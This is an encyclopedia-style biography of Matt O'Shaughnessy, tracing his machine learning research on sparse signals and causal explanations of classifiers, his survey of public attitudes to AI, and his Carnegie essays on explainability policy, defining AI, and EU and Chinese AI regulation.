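# Matt O'Shaughnessy's career: machine learning research, the Carnegie Endowment and the State Department

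## Engineering training and machine learning research at Georgia Tech, 2012–2021

Matt O'Shaughnessy, who signs his technical papers Matthew R. O'Shaughnessy, is an American electrical engineer who moved from machine learning research into AI policy. He entered the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta in 2012 and finished his doctoral thesis there in October 2021. In July 2022 he became a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank whose profile *Matt O'Shaughnessy* now lists him as a former fellow. He also went to work for the US State Department. *Matthew O'Shaughnessy*, an undated profile on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives his title there as AI Policy Fellow in the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL). The public record does not settle exactly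 when he held the post.

### Degrees and early engineering work

In his February 2023 CV, O'Shaughnessy lists three Georgia Tech degrees: a bachelor's in electrical engineering (2012–2016, with highest honors), a master's in mathematics (2016–2019) and a PhD in electrical and computer engineering (2016–2021). Mark Davenport and Christopher Rozell, professors in the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, advised his doctorate. From 2017 to 2021 he held a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, a US defence award for doctoral students. He says that about 5 percent of applicants receive it and that it was worth more than $250,000 in total.

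His early jobs were mostly in signal processing, the branch of engineering that recovers information from measurements. He spent three full-time semesters between 2014 and 2015 in the Electro-Optical Systems Lab of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm. In 2015 he co-wrote three reports for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on lidar, or laser mapping, through a sea surface whose waves bend the beam. That summer he interned in the signal processing algorithms group at Boeing Satellite Systems, and the next summer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. His undergraduate thesis was instead about recommendation systems, and how to work out a person's tastes from a series of choices between two items.

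Two smaller fellowships were closer to his later work. He took part in Georgia Tech's Sam Nunn Security Program in 2019–2020. In 2021 he joined the Science ATL Communication Fellowship, which trains young scientists to explain their work to the public (Georgia Tech, *O'Shaughnessy Tapped for Science ATL Communication Fellowship*, 2021).

O'Shaughnessy's thesis, *Structure and Causality in Understanding Complex Systems* (2021), combines several seemingly unrelated projects. He tried to find what causes what in a system without experimenting on it. To do this, he used structure, meaning regularities that make data simpler than they look. For example, an image with hundreds of pixels may vary in only a handful of independent ways. He used structure to collect data efficiently, explain machine learning systems, and work out which of several interacting systems influences which. In a fourth part,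 he used surveys to model attitudes toward AI.

### Sparse signals that change over time

To an engineer, a signal is a list of numbers that describes something measurable. It is sparse if nearly all the numbers are zero when the signal is written in a suitable form. MRI and CT scans are the standard medical examples. A few weights on small wave-like patterns describe the image accurately, and those weights change slowly as organs move. Recovering 500 unrelated numbers ordinarily takes about 500 measurements, but far fewer can be enough if only a few of the numbers are nonzero.

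*Sparse Bayesian Learning with Dynamic Filtering for Inference of Time-Varying Sparse Signals* (O'Shaughnessy, Davenport and Rozell, 2019) extended an existing recovery method to signals that change over time. In sparse Bayesian learning, each unknown number starts with a prior, a bell curve centred on zero. The narrower the curve, the stronger the measurements must be to move the estimate away from zero. The standard algorithm starts without favouring any particular width. The new one runs the previous moment's estimate through a model of how the signal changes, which gives a prediction x̃ᵢ for each number i, and then favours a variance of x̃ᵢ² for that number's curve. A number predicted to be large therefore needs little new evidence to move away from zero, while one predicted to be zero tends to stay there. Because the prediction affects only the widths of the curves, a bad prediction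 does limited damage.

They tested this on synthetic signals of 512 numbers, 16 of them nonzero, with 240 trials at each setting. With accurate predictions, the method needed far fewer measurements than the standard algorithm, and even with badly flawed ones it needed somewhat fewer. The result for flawed predictions is a little generous, because for each level of error the researchers picked the value of ξ, which sets how much weight the prediction gets, that gave the smallest reconstruction error. They could do so because they had made the signals and knew the right answers, which someone running a hospital scanner would not know.

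### Explaining a black-box classifier

Machine learning means building software that infers patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as labeling an image as an 8 or a loan application as a bad risk. Many classifiers are black boxes, meaning that people can see the outputs but can't easily tell from the inner workings how the program produced them.

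In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues proposed a way to explain such a classifier after it has been built. They presented the paper that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They began by defining a feature of the data as part of the explanation if changing that feature alone changes the classifier's output.

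Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, and an engineer looks for a change to the application that would reverse the decision. Georgia Tech's *Generative Causal Explanations for Black-Box Classifiers*, the page on which the university offers the method for licensing, includes an example of how this goes wrong, in which the applicant learns that the loan would have been approved with a negative number of late payments. That could be true of the software, since a program that scores two late payments will also score minus two. But no such application exists, so the applicant can't use the advice, and the explanation describes how the classifier behaves on data it will never receive. An explanation method therefore needs a way to alter examples while keeping them realistic.

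#### The generative model

For this, the researchers trained a generative model, a second program that produces new examples resembling those in a given collection. Its function g turns a short list of numbers, the hidden factors, into a complete example such as an image. The classifier then processes that example like any other.

The list consists of K factors, written α, which should have a large influence on the classifier's output, and L factors, written β, which supply whatever else the model needs to make realistic examples and need not affect the output. In the paper's example, which uses coloured shapes and a classifier that detects colour, α should end up controlling the colour and β the shape. The model learns this split during training, guided by the classifier's probabilities, so nobody has to label colour or shape in advance.

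The method requires more access to the classifier than "black box" may suggest. Training uses the probability of each category and the classifier's gradient, which measures how those probabilities respond to tiny changes in the input. A bank's engineers could obtain the gradient, but not a rejected applicant who sees only a yes or no.

#### Measuring influence

To put a number on the influence of α, the authors took a measure called information flow from earlier work by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani. It captures how the distribution of outputs changes when someone intervenes and sets a factor to a chosen value. Simpler measures such as the average causal effect compare only averages and can miss part of the influence. Since the hidden factors here are independent of one another, information flow reduces to a familiar quantity, mutual information:

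I(α; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | α)]

Y is the category that the classifier outputs, and H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain the output is. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains once α is known. For example, if a perfect colour classifier sorts pictures that are half red and half blue, with the shapes mixed evenly across both colours, its output is equally likely to be either colour. Knowing a picture's colour removes all of this uncertainty, so colour has the largest possible influence, while knowing its shape removes none, so shape has zero influence.

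Mutual information in general measures correlation, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out. It can be read as causal only under their model, in which independent factors produce the example and the example produces the classifier's output. The causal claim applies only to that output, so a factor that changes a loan score may have no bearing on whether borrowers repay. The researchers intended this because they wanted to explain the program, whether or not it is right.

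#### The objective

Training looks for the function g that makes the following sum as large as possible:

C(α, Y) + λ · D(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

C(α, Y) is the influence of α on the output, equal to the mutual information above. X is the real data, p(X) is its distribution, and p(g(α, β)) is the distribution of the examples the generative model produces. D measures how closely the two distributions match and is higher when they match more closely. The parameter λ sets the weight of realism relative to influence.

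Without the second term, the model can increase α's influence by generating impossible examples, such as a negative number of late payments. If λ is too large, the model produces realistic examples but α explains little.

The authors first analysed simple cases. For a classifier that separates two categories with a straight boundary, they proved that the best α moves examples directly across the boundary, while every β moves them along it. A second classifier gives a high probability of "yes" only when two conditions both hold. With a small λ, two causal factors both point toward the corner where the conditions overlap, so they duplicate each other. A larger λ makes them point in different directions, because two factors pointing the same way cannot reproduce the spread of the data.

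The paper gives a procedure for choosing the remaining parameters, K, L and λ. It starts by training with β factors alone, adding more until realism stops improving. It then converts them into α factors one at a time, raising λ whenever realism declines, and stops when further conversions no longer add influence.

#### The image experiments

The image experiments used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an image into hidden factors and the other rebuilds the image from them. The first classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images, with 99.6 percent accuracy on test images. The procedure gave one causal factor and seven noncausal ones. Gradually changing the causal factor turned 3s into 8s and back, switching the classifier's output along the way, while slant and stroke thickness stayed the same.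 Changing the other seven altered stylistic features like these but did not affect the output. In a further test with the digits 1, 4 and 9, changing one of two causal factors made the left branch of a 4 curl over and close into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed the same.

They compared these results with those of four popular methods: LIME, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and L2X. All four produce a kind of heat map that marks which parts of an image affect the output. A heat map can show that the left side of a digit matters, but not whether the reason is the open loop, the thickness of the stroke or the tilt, since all of these occupy the same pixels. This is a good point, but the comparison consists of one 3 and one 8 that the reader judges by eye. The researchers did not test whether their explanations helped people understand the classifier better.

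The more rigorous evidence comes from Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The classifier sorted T-shirts, dresses and coats, a harder task, with 95.2 percent accuracy. The recipe gave two causal factors and four noncausal ones. O'Shaughnessy and his coauthors replaced one factor at a time with a random value, rebuilt the image and ran the classifier again. Accuracy fell significantly when they changed a causal factor and almost not at all when they changed a noncausal one. Researchers often run this kind of test by blanking out pixels, which produces images unlike any in the training data, so accuracy may drop only because the images are strange. Rebuilding the image with the generative model largely avoids that problem.

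Together, the two causal factors had an influence of 1.03 nats (a unit of information), out of a maximum of about 1.1 for three categories. From this the authors calculated that someone who knew only those two factors could predict the classifier's output with an error of at most 5 percent. The calculation concerns images the model generates, so it applies to real clothing only to the extent that those images are realistic, which depends on the model's size. When the authors shrank the model from 64 filters per layer to 8, the factors still separated roughly as intended, but the images only weakly resembled the originals.

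None of the experiments used loan or medical data, although both are among the paper's motivating examples. This gap matters because a person in these tests learns what a hidden factor means by watching a picture change, and a loan file contains much less visual information.

The method also reflects its time, in that it explains the classifier from the outside and was demonstrated on images 28 pixels wide. Researchers have since focused more on the inside of models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) covers both experiments that alter a model's internal components to see how the output changes and models designed to be interpretable from the start. Other researchers have continued to work from the outside. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani and colleagues, 2025) allows for unmeasured common causes among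 the features, whereas the 2020 method assumes independent factors.

#### The patent application

Georgia Tech tried to turn the method into a product. It filed a provisional US patent application in June 2020, an international application a year later and a full US application in December 2022. The full application, published as *Methods for Generating and Providing Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), lists possible uses in medical diagnosis, loan approval, the selection of job candidates and facial recognition. In the first round of review, the US examiner rejected all 18 claims as an abstract idea, reasoning that a person could carry out the steps mentally or with pencil and paper, and also raised obviousness. The claims mention only "a quantifying metric" and "a learning framework" and contain none of the mathematics, though the examiner's reasoning seems odd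 for a method that involves training a neural network for 8,000 steps. The rejection was not final, and the patent tracker Prosecution Insights still showed the case at that stage on May 29, 2026.

Georgia Tech advertises "increased trust" to potential licensees as a benefit of the method. In the 2020 paper, however, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warned that explanation tools can leave people with a "deceptively incomplete understanding" of a system, or with false assurance that it is fair. They thought this criticism might apply especially to their own method, which uses one neural network to explain another. They wanted explanations that the nontechnical people who deploy and regulate these systems could understand easily and precisely, and called for more research on how users read them. O'Shaughnessy later returned to regulators' needs in a paper on the policy uses of explainability.

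## From technical research to policy questions, 2019–2023

O'Shaughnessy began policy work midway through his doctorate, while still publishing on signal processing. For 2019–2020 he joined the Sam Nunn Security Program, part of Georgia Tech's school of international affairs. In September 2020 he wrote about disinformation for a column the school runs in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

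In 2020 O'Shaughnessy also joined the AI Policy Committee of IEEE-USA, the American arm of the engineers' professional association IEEE. According to his CV, he co-chaired its subcommittee on the democratic use of AI from 2021 and was vice chair of the whole committee from 2022. When he won the Science ATL fellowship in 2021, Georgia Tech described him as interested in science policy and already working on public opinion about AI. In 2022 he turned down a Presidential Management Fellowship, which brings people with advanced degrees into the federal government, but he gives no reason in the CV.

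### Machine learning and disinformation

O'Shaughnessy's Cipher Brief article, *Will Machine Learning Supercharge Online Disinformation?*, covers three ways machine learning could help people spread falsehoods. One is targeting. People tend to believe simple, negative, repeated messages that fit what they already think. Software that estimates from someone's browsing history which product they will buy can also estimate which false story they will believe, and social media platforms already do much of this targeting for advertisers. O'Shaughnessy thought platforms could refuse to sell advertising to political or foreign actors. He also thought they could give advertisers only coarse figures on how users respond, which would make it hard for outsiders to build their own targeting tools.

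He was less worried, in the short term, about software that writes propaganda. Language models could already produce fake news articles that readers struggled to tell from real ones. But he compared the models to a child who blurts out a phrase overheard the day before, and thought they could not yet argue reliably toward a chosen propaganda aim. Today's chatbots do this easily, so that part of the article is out of date. His larger worry, which didn't depend on how well the models wrote, was that a flood of fabrications would make people doubt that any single truth exists, and then find it easier to hold on to wrong beliefs.

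The last danger is the platforms' own feeds. An algorithm that selects posts to keep people scrolling will often pick ones that are simple, negative and emotional, as effective disinformation tends to be. Many of these algorithms are so opaque that even the companies have trouble working out how they affect users. Fixing the feeds would also cost the companies advertising revenue, so O'Shaughnessy wanted regulators to remove the competitive advantage a company gains by not fixing them. He still expected the most effective defences to be nontechnical, especially teaching people to judge information. He doesn't compare the two kinds of defence, so this ranking is more an opinion than a finding.

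### The survey of attitudes to AI

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) appeared in *Science and Public Policy* in October 2022. O'Shaughnessy wrote it with Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University; Lav Varshney, an engineer at the University of Illinois; and his doctoral advisers, Rozell and Davenport. They used a survey to study why people support or oppose AI. Earlier polls had mostly compared groups by traits such as age, sex and income, but this one also asked about people's broader values.

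The researchers ran two online surveys in April and May 2021. One reached 3,524 US adults through a commercial panel that matches the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The other reached the paper's "experts", 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course in Georgia Tech's online programme.

Both groups answered questions about AI in general and about six uses of it: predicting where crime will occur, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and product recommendations, and controlling weapons. Before answering questions about each use, they read one sentence for it and one against. For self-driving cars, the argument for was that they could prevent accidents caused by human error, and the argument against was that they might malfunction or be hacked. To limit fatigue, each member of the public was asked about only three uses, while the students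 were asked about all six.

Each time, respondents used five-point scales to rate whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether people should use it. They also rated whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". The researchers asked these last two questions separately because someone may want rules for AI without wanting the government to write them.

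#### How the statistical model works

The survey measured four values, with four questions each:

- Individualism: the view that people should look after their own well-being without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism: a preference for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power.
- Risk aversion: a tendency to avoid small risks even at the cost of larger benefits.
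- Techno-scepticism: discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

The authors then used a structural equation model, a set of linked equations that researchers usually draw as boxes joined by arrows. Each arrow has a number, which for the arrow from techno-scepticism to support for AI use is the average change in support when scepticism rises by one unit and the other factors leading to support stay the same. In this model, arrows run from demographic traits and values to perceived benefit, and from all three to support for using, managing and regulating AI. A value can therefore influence support directly, or indirectly by changing how much benefit a person expects. Software adjusts the numbers until the model's correlations are as close as possible to those in the survey.

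To check whether values mattered, the researchers removed the arrows from values to attitudes and fitted the model again. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the score fell from 0.903 to 0.822. Removing the arrows from perceived benefit to support lowered it only to 0.882. The full model explained only 20 percent of the variation in support for government regulation, and without the values that fell to 8 percent.

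#### Which values predicted support

Among the public, individualists were more supportive of using AI and techno-sceptics less supportive, much as with other technologies. Unexpectedly, egalitarianism and risk aversion also predicted more support, though they usually go with wariness of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and his coauthors suggest that egalitarians may see automated systems as a check on unfair hierarchies, although many AI developers now regard bias in such systems as a serious problem.

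The model holds techno-scepticism constant, so its result on risk compares cautious people with less cautious people who are equally sceptical of technology. Cautious people as a whole could still be more hesitant about AI.

People who expected to benefit from AI were much more willing to see it used, but this expectation had little effect on their views about regulating it. Those views were more closely tied to political orientation and individualism. Older and more conservative respondents were less supportive of both AI and government regulation of it. People who had higher incomes, worked in analytical jobs or lived in cities were more supportive of using AI and more likely to want it managed and regulated.

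#### How the students differed from the public

The students were far more positive about AI than the public. On five-point scales, their average support for using AI was 1.17 points higher, and their average expectation of personal benefit was 1.04 points higher. They also favored careful management slightly more, by 0.28 points. On government regulation, the two groups differed by only 0.02 points.

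That near-tie on AI in general hides a disagreement about particular uses. The students strongly supported AI for driving, diagnosis and automating work, and were wary of it in weapons, policing and recommendations. The public's answers varied much less by use. The students were much more likely than the public to want government regulation of AI in weapons and predictive policing. A legislator who looked only at the lukewarm support for regulating "AI" would miss the stronger support for regulating these two uses.

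Egalitarian members of the public were also more supportive of AI weapons, while egalitarian students were less supportive. The authors think the public may have been responding to the survey's statement that such weapons could put fewer service members in danger. This is plausible, and it raises a problem for the rest of the survey, because some respondents may have known little about the subject beyond the survey's two sentences about it.

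Support for managing AI is strong, but support for government regulation is weaker. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that governments have to earn trust in how they govern AI. They suggest working through institutions that Americans trust more, such as universities, and holding structured discussions between experts and the public.

#### What the survey cannot show

The survey cannot establish what causes these attitudes. The researchers chose the direction of each arrow in their model in advance, and a model with some arrows reversed could fit the data equally well. For example, they assumed that people support AI because they expect benefits, but people may also expect benefits because they already like AI. They acknowledge that their main evidence for the arrows is theoretical.

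The term "experts" also fits the students only loosely, since just 11.8 percent worked directly in AI and most had software or other computing jobs. There were too few students to run the full model, so the comparison of the role of values in the two groups relies on a simpler, exploratory analysis. The public sample came from an online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than Americans in general. About a quarter of its respondents were in the least attentive group, but removing them changed the results little.

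All the answers also date from before ChatGPT. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports later Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, so they were closer to the field than O'Shaughnessy's students. Among the experts, 76 percent thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24 percent of the public. In 2021, 45 percent of the public had expected to benefit, but the questions differ too much to read this as a fall of 21 points.

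The two groups again had similar views on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of the experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Fewer Republicans (55 percent) than Democrats (64 percent) had this worry, which fits the political divide in the 2021 data.

That divide may depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 percent to 74 percent. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 percent to 61 percent. Over that period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Confidence in the government is different from wanting regulation, but the reversal supports the 2022 paper's view that people's general politics shape their opinions on governing AI.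 It is also a reason for caution about the paper's finding on conservatives, which comes from a survey taken in the first months of a Democratic presidency.

### Five policy uses of explainability

By February 2023, O'Shaughnessy was at Carnegie, where he was also writing essays on AI rules. The 2020 paper on causal explanations had ended with a call to serve regulators. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) asked what regulators want from explainability, the degree to which people can get a usable account of why a model produced an output. An earlier review had found references to transparency or explainability in 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents. Drawing on policy records and interviews, he identified five policy uses of explainability and studied a case of each.

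| Use | What the explanation is for | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a specific legal requirement | Giving the reasons that the law demands | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Getting approval in a heavily regulated industry | Justifying a complex model to the regulator | Colorado's 2021 law on unfair discrimination in insurance |
| Deciding liability | Helping to prove or disprove that a system caused harm | The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive |
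| Managing risk under flexible guidance | Helping a company understand the risks of its own models | US Federal Reserve guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7 |
| Opening models and data to outsiders | Making disclosed information more useful | Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment |

#### Explaining a rejected loan

The credit law has the most precise requirements. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender that rejects an applicant must give "specific reasons". These must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender does not have to explain how each factor affected the result, and according to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

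Under one method the commentary accepts, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose the average applicant gets 40 points for length of employment and 30 for credit history, and a rejected applicant gets 15 and 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so the letter would list length of employment first. This works well when a lender adds up points. In a complex machine learning model, the effect of a short employment history may depend on a dozen other entries in the file, and there may be no separate score to compare.

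Engineers can approximate such a model with a simpler one and take the reasons from that. In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, warned that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. It added that lenders could not use the excuse that their technology was too complicated to understand. Under the previous administration, the bureau had stressed the regulation's flexibility and encouraged lenders to experiment. O'Shaughnessy's 2020 method avoids this approximation problem because it runs the real classifier. But its hidden factors have no names, and a rejection letter needs reasons such as "limited credit experience".

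The requirement is meant to help applicants improve or correct their credit records and to discourage discrimination. O'Shaughnessy reports disagreement about whether it does either. An officer at one lender argued that having to disclose the reasons makes developers think harder about which variables they use, while critics say that applicants can rarely act on the letters. He is more confident that the rules have made lenders cautious. Lenders may choose simpler models for important decisions, and a market has developed for software designed to satisfy Regulation B.

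#### The gap between policy and technique

O'Shaughnessy concludes that explanation techniques are often "too complex, too uncertain, and too restricted" for policymakers to use. Colorado's insurance regulator, for example, oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff and is unlikely to have the resources to judge complex technical explanations of their models. Early discussion of the state's rules focused instead on testing whether insurers' decisions produced racial disparities.

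The uncertainty matters most in court. Different techniques can explain the same decision differently, and there is no accepted way to choose between them. A company that never used any could therefore argue that the results would have been unclear anyway. Each technique also covers only a small part of a system. A regulator with an accurate explanation of one rejected loan, for instance, still wouldn't know whether the lender rejects women more often than men.

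Explanations fit better where the rules are flexible. The Federal Reserve advises banks to apply a variety of tests because one is rarely enough, and several imperfect explanations can together provide useful evidence. O'Shaughnessy cautions that this approach works best when companies and regulators want the same thing, as some argue they do in banking, where neither benefits from faulty models.

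Idaho's law, by contrast, requires disclosure but no explanations. The bill originally banned pretrial risk tools, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, unless they were "free from bias". Witnesses pointed out that definitions of fairness conflict, and asked who would carry out the assessments and pay for them. Once the sponsors had cut the bill back to disclosure, it passed almost unanimously, even though legislators still disagreed about whether there was a problem. Defence lawyers, researchers and campaigners have to make sense of the disclosed material themselves. More than three years later, O'Shaughnessy found it difficult to measure what the law had changed.

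He recommended that researchers develop a small set of standard requirements for explanations, so that a regulator without technical staff could choose a suitable one. He wanted policymakers to specify whom an explanation is for and what it should achieve, and to consider audits, disclosure and liability as other ways to hold companies accountable. Four of his five cases are American, and he chose them to illustrate different uses, so they can't show how common these problems are. They do make the credit bureau's position seem difficult, because it was demanding accurate reasons from lenders while doubting one of the main techniques for producing them.

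## Essays on AI rules at the Carnegie Endowment, 2022–2023

O'Shaughnessy joined the Carnegie Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program as a visiting fellow in July 2022. The program studies how governments and companies can manage the risks of cyber attacks and of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. According to Carnegie, his research examined how such technologies affect democracy, inequality and human rights. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so his essays represent only his and his coauthors' views.

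### What counts as AI

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on the city's growing use of AI. Its members soon got stuck on which "automated decision systems" to cover. At one hearing, a city agency complained that the definition was so broad it might include formulas in a spreadsheet. The task force set out to address the city's use of these systems, but by the end of its eighteen months it was only trying to define them.

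*One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition* (2022), O'Shaughnessy's first essay for Carnegie, opens with this example. He thought that anyone defining AI for regulation faces two trade-offs, one over wording and one over scope.

Lawmakers can use a human-based definition, which describes AI by comparison with human intelligence. A US Department of Defense strategy, for instance, called it "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Such a definition easily covers new inventions, but a company may struggle to tell whether it covers a given product. Lawmakers can instead use a capability-based definition, which lists technical functions. The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Companies can check their products against such a list, but the list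 goes out of date.

O'Shaughnessy's example was software that generates pictures and deepfakes, which arguably makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. The EU's draft AI law had already added "content" to the OECD's list. ChatGPT, released eight weeks after he published the essay, made the gap obvious. The OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) records that member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023. The OECD's list now includes "content" too.

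*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, supports O'Shaughnessy's warning in two ways. It describes a wider push after ChatGPT to revise capability-based definitions, and it reports that US lawmakers most often reuse, unchanged, a 2018 defence law's definition, which relies partly on comparisons with human thinking. But the handbook also describes an option that his first trade-off leaves out. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill first introduced in 2019, covers software according to the decisions it affects, whatever technology it uses, and its definition needed no update for ChatGPT. O'Shaughnessy came close to this idea when he praised a UNESCO document for focusing on AI's effects instead of defining it precisely.

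### Old algorithms and the cost of a broad scope

Lawmakers have to decide whether an AI law should cover only complex modern systems or classical algorithms as well. Complex systems raise distinct problems because they are often black boxes and can fail unexpectedly in situations that their training data did not include. O'Shaughnessy accepted that a law covering only these systems is also easier to enforce and comply with.

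O'Shaughnessy still advised regulators to default to a broad scope. His main example was the UK's exam-grading algorithm of 2020. After the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams, regulators calculated grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. They used decades-old statistical methods, yet students and parents raised the same complaints about bias and secrecy that people make about modern AI, and senior officials resigned. A law limited to deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances in AI, would not have covered the grading algorithm. He thought regulators should narrow the scope only when they could not otherwise enforce the law, or when only complex systems cause the harm in question.

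The obvious objection is the compliance burden. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a company can be fined up to 7 percent of its annual worldwide turnover for a prohibited use of AI and up to 3 percent for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), published on the legal blog Data Protection Report, explains that companies and campaigners lobbied hard over the definition because it determines who can face these penalties. A firm might therefore pay lawyers to examine every scoring tool it owns. But the burden depends heavily on what the Act requires of software that meets the definition. Most of that software faces no binding duties, so its makers' main expense is confirming this.

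The EU adopted a narrower scope than O'Shaughnessy recommended. Its final definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An explanatory passage in the Act excludes simpler traditional software and programs that only follow rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) still count some older technology as AI, such as early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by doctors. But they exclude basic data processing, simple prediction and classical heuristics (rules of thumb). Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that assesses positions without learning from experience. Another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system*, lists Excel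 formulas, the subject of the argument in New York, among the excluded tools.

The UK's grading algorithm would be a harder case. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established methods such as logistic regression, a decades-old way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the Act must cover logistic regression when an agency uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The objection matches O'Shaughnessy's point about classical algorithms, since a person who loses a benefit is harmed just as much when the method is simple. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

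He also suggested that legislators pass a broad, human-based definition and that agencies then write precise ones for particular problems, updating them as technology changed. This became harder in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Cavello and colleagues conclude that Congress must now get its definitions right itself, which goes slightly too far. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, but it can no longer leave the wording vague and count on the courts to accept the agency's definition.

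### Horizontal and vertical regulation

O'Shaughnessy and Matt Sheehan, Carnegie's specialist on Chinese AI, considered how many laws lawmakers should write once they know what they are regulating. Sheehan had lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a news correspondent, and had then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. He speaks and reads Mandarin.

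*Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) compared the EU's draft AI Act with China's first regulations on algorithms. The EU leaned toward horizontal regulation, in which one broad law covers many uses of AI, while China leaned toward vertical regulation, with separate rules for particular uses or types of AI.

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. The essay described them like this:

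| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, certain types of biometrics | A ban |
| High | Law enforcement, hiring | Requirements before and after the system goes on the market |
| Limited | Chatbots, emotion detection | Transparency requirements |
| Minimal | Most uses | Voluntary measures only |

The Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies translate them into technical detail. For example, the Act might require a hiring tool to be accurate, while a standard would set out how to measure accuracy. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but doing so is the easiest way to comply. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan liked the flexibility of this system but saw a risk that industry, which has historically driven the standards process, would write itself weak rules.

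China's regulators started with recommendation algorithms, which select what people see online, and issued rules for them in December 2021. The rules required companies to spread "positive energy", which in practice means content that suits the Communist Party. They also barred excessive price discrimination and protected delivery workers scheduled by algorithms. Regulators added the protections for workers after academics and journalists documented dangerous conditions, as Sheehan (2023) recounts in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*.

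A second regulation, from November 2022, covered deep synthesis, the Chinese term for software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. It required labels on content that might mislead the public, and consent from people whose faces or voices were altered. Neither regulation's requirements would make sense for the other technology. For example, the first regulation's protections for delivery drivers would be irrelevant to a deepfake app.

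The two regulations nevertheless share an algorithm registry. Developers of algorithms that could influence public opinion must tell the government how they trained and deployed the algorithms and which datasets they used. They must also assess the security risks themselves. The public sees only a limited version of each filing. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan called the registry a horizontal element in a vertical system because regulators can reuse it each time they write a new rule.

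They concluded that neither horizontal nor vertical regulation is enough on its own. A single law cannot set meaningful requirements for software as varied as a hiring tool and a medical scanner. Unconnected laws give companies conflicting duties and make each new department start from nothing. Horizontal regulation also needs a legislature that can amend it as technology changes, while vertical regulation needs agencies that coordinate and have enough money and expertise, so the better choice depends on the country. This conclusion is sensible but hard to disprove, because almost any real law mixes the two approaches.

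#### How the two systems developed

The EU's experience since then has supported the essay's conclusion, but not all of O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's optimism about the tiers. They expected regulators to fit new applications into the existing categories. This works badly for a model such as the one behind ChatGPT, which people can use to write a harmless poem or make a hiring decision. The final Act, though a horizontal law, therefore added what amounts to a vertical rule, with separate duties for general-purpose AI models.

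The reliance on standards also caused trouble. Duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The standards were running late when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The essay had raised the concern that industry would make the standards too weak, but it did not address the possibility that they might not be ready in time.

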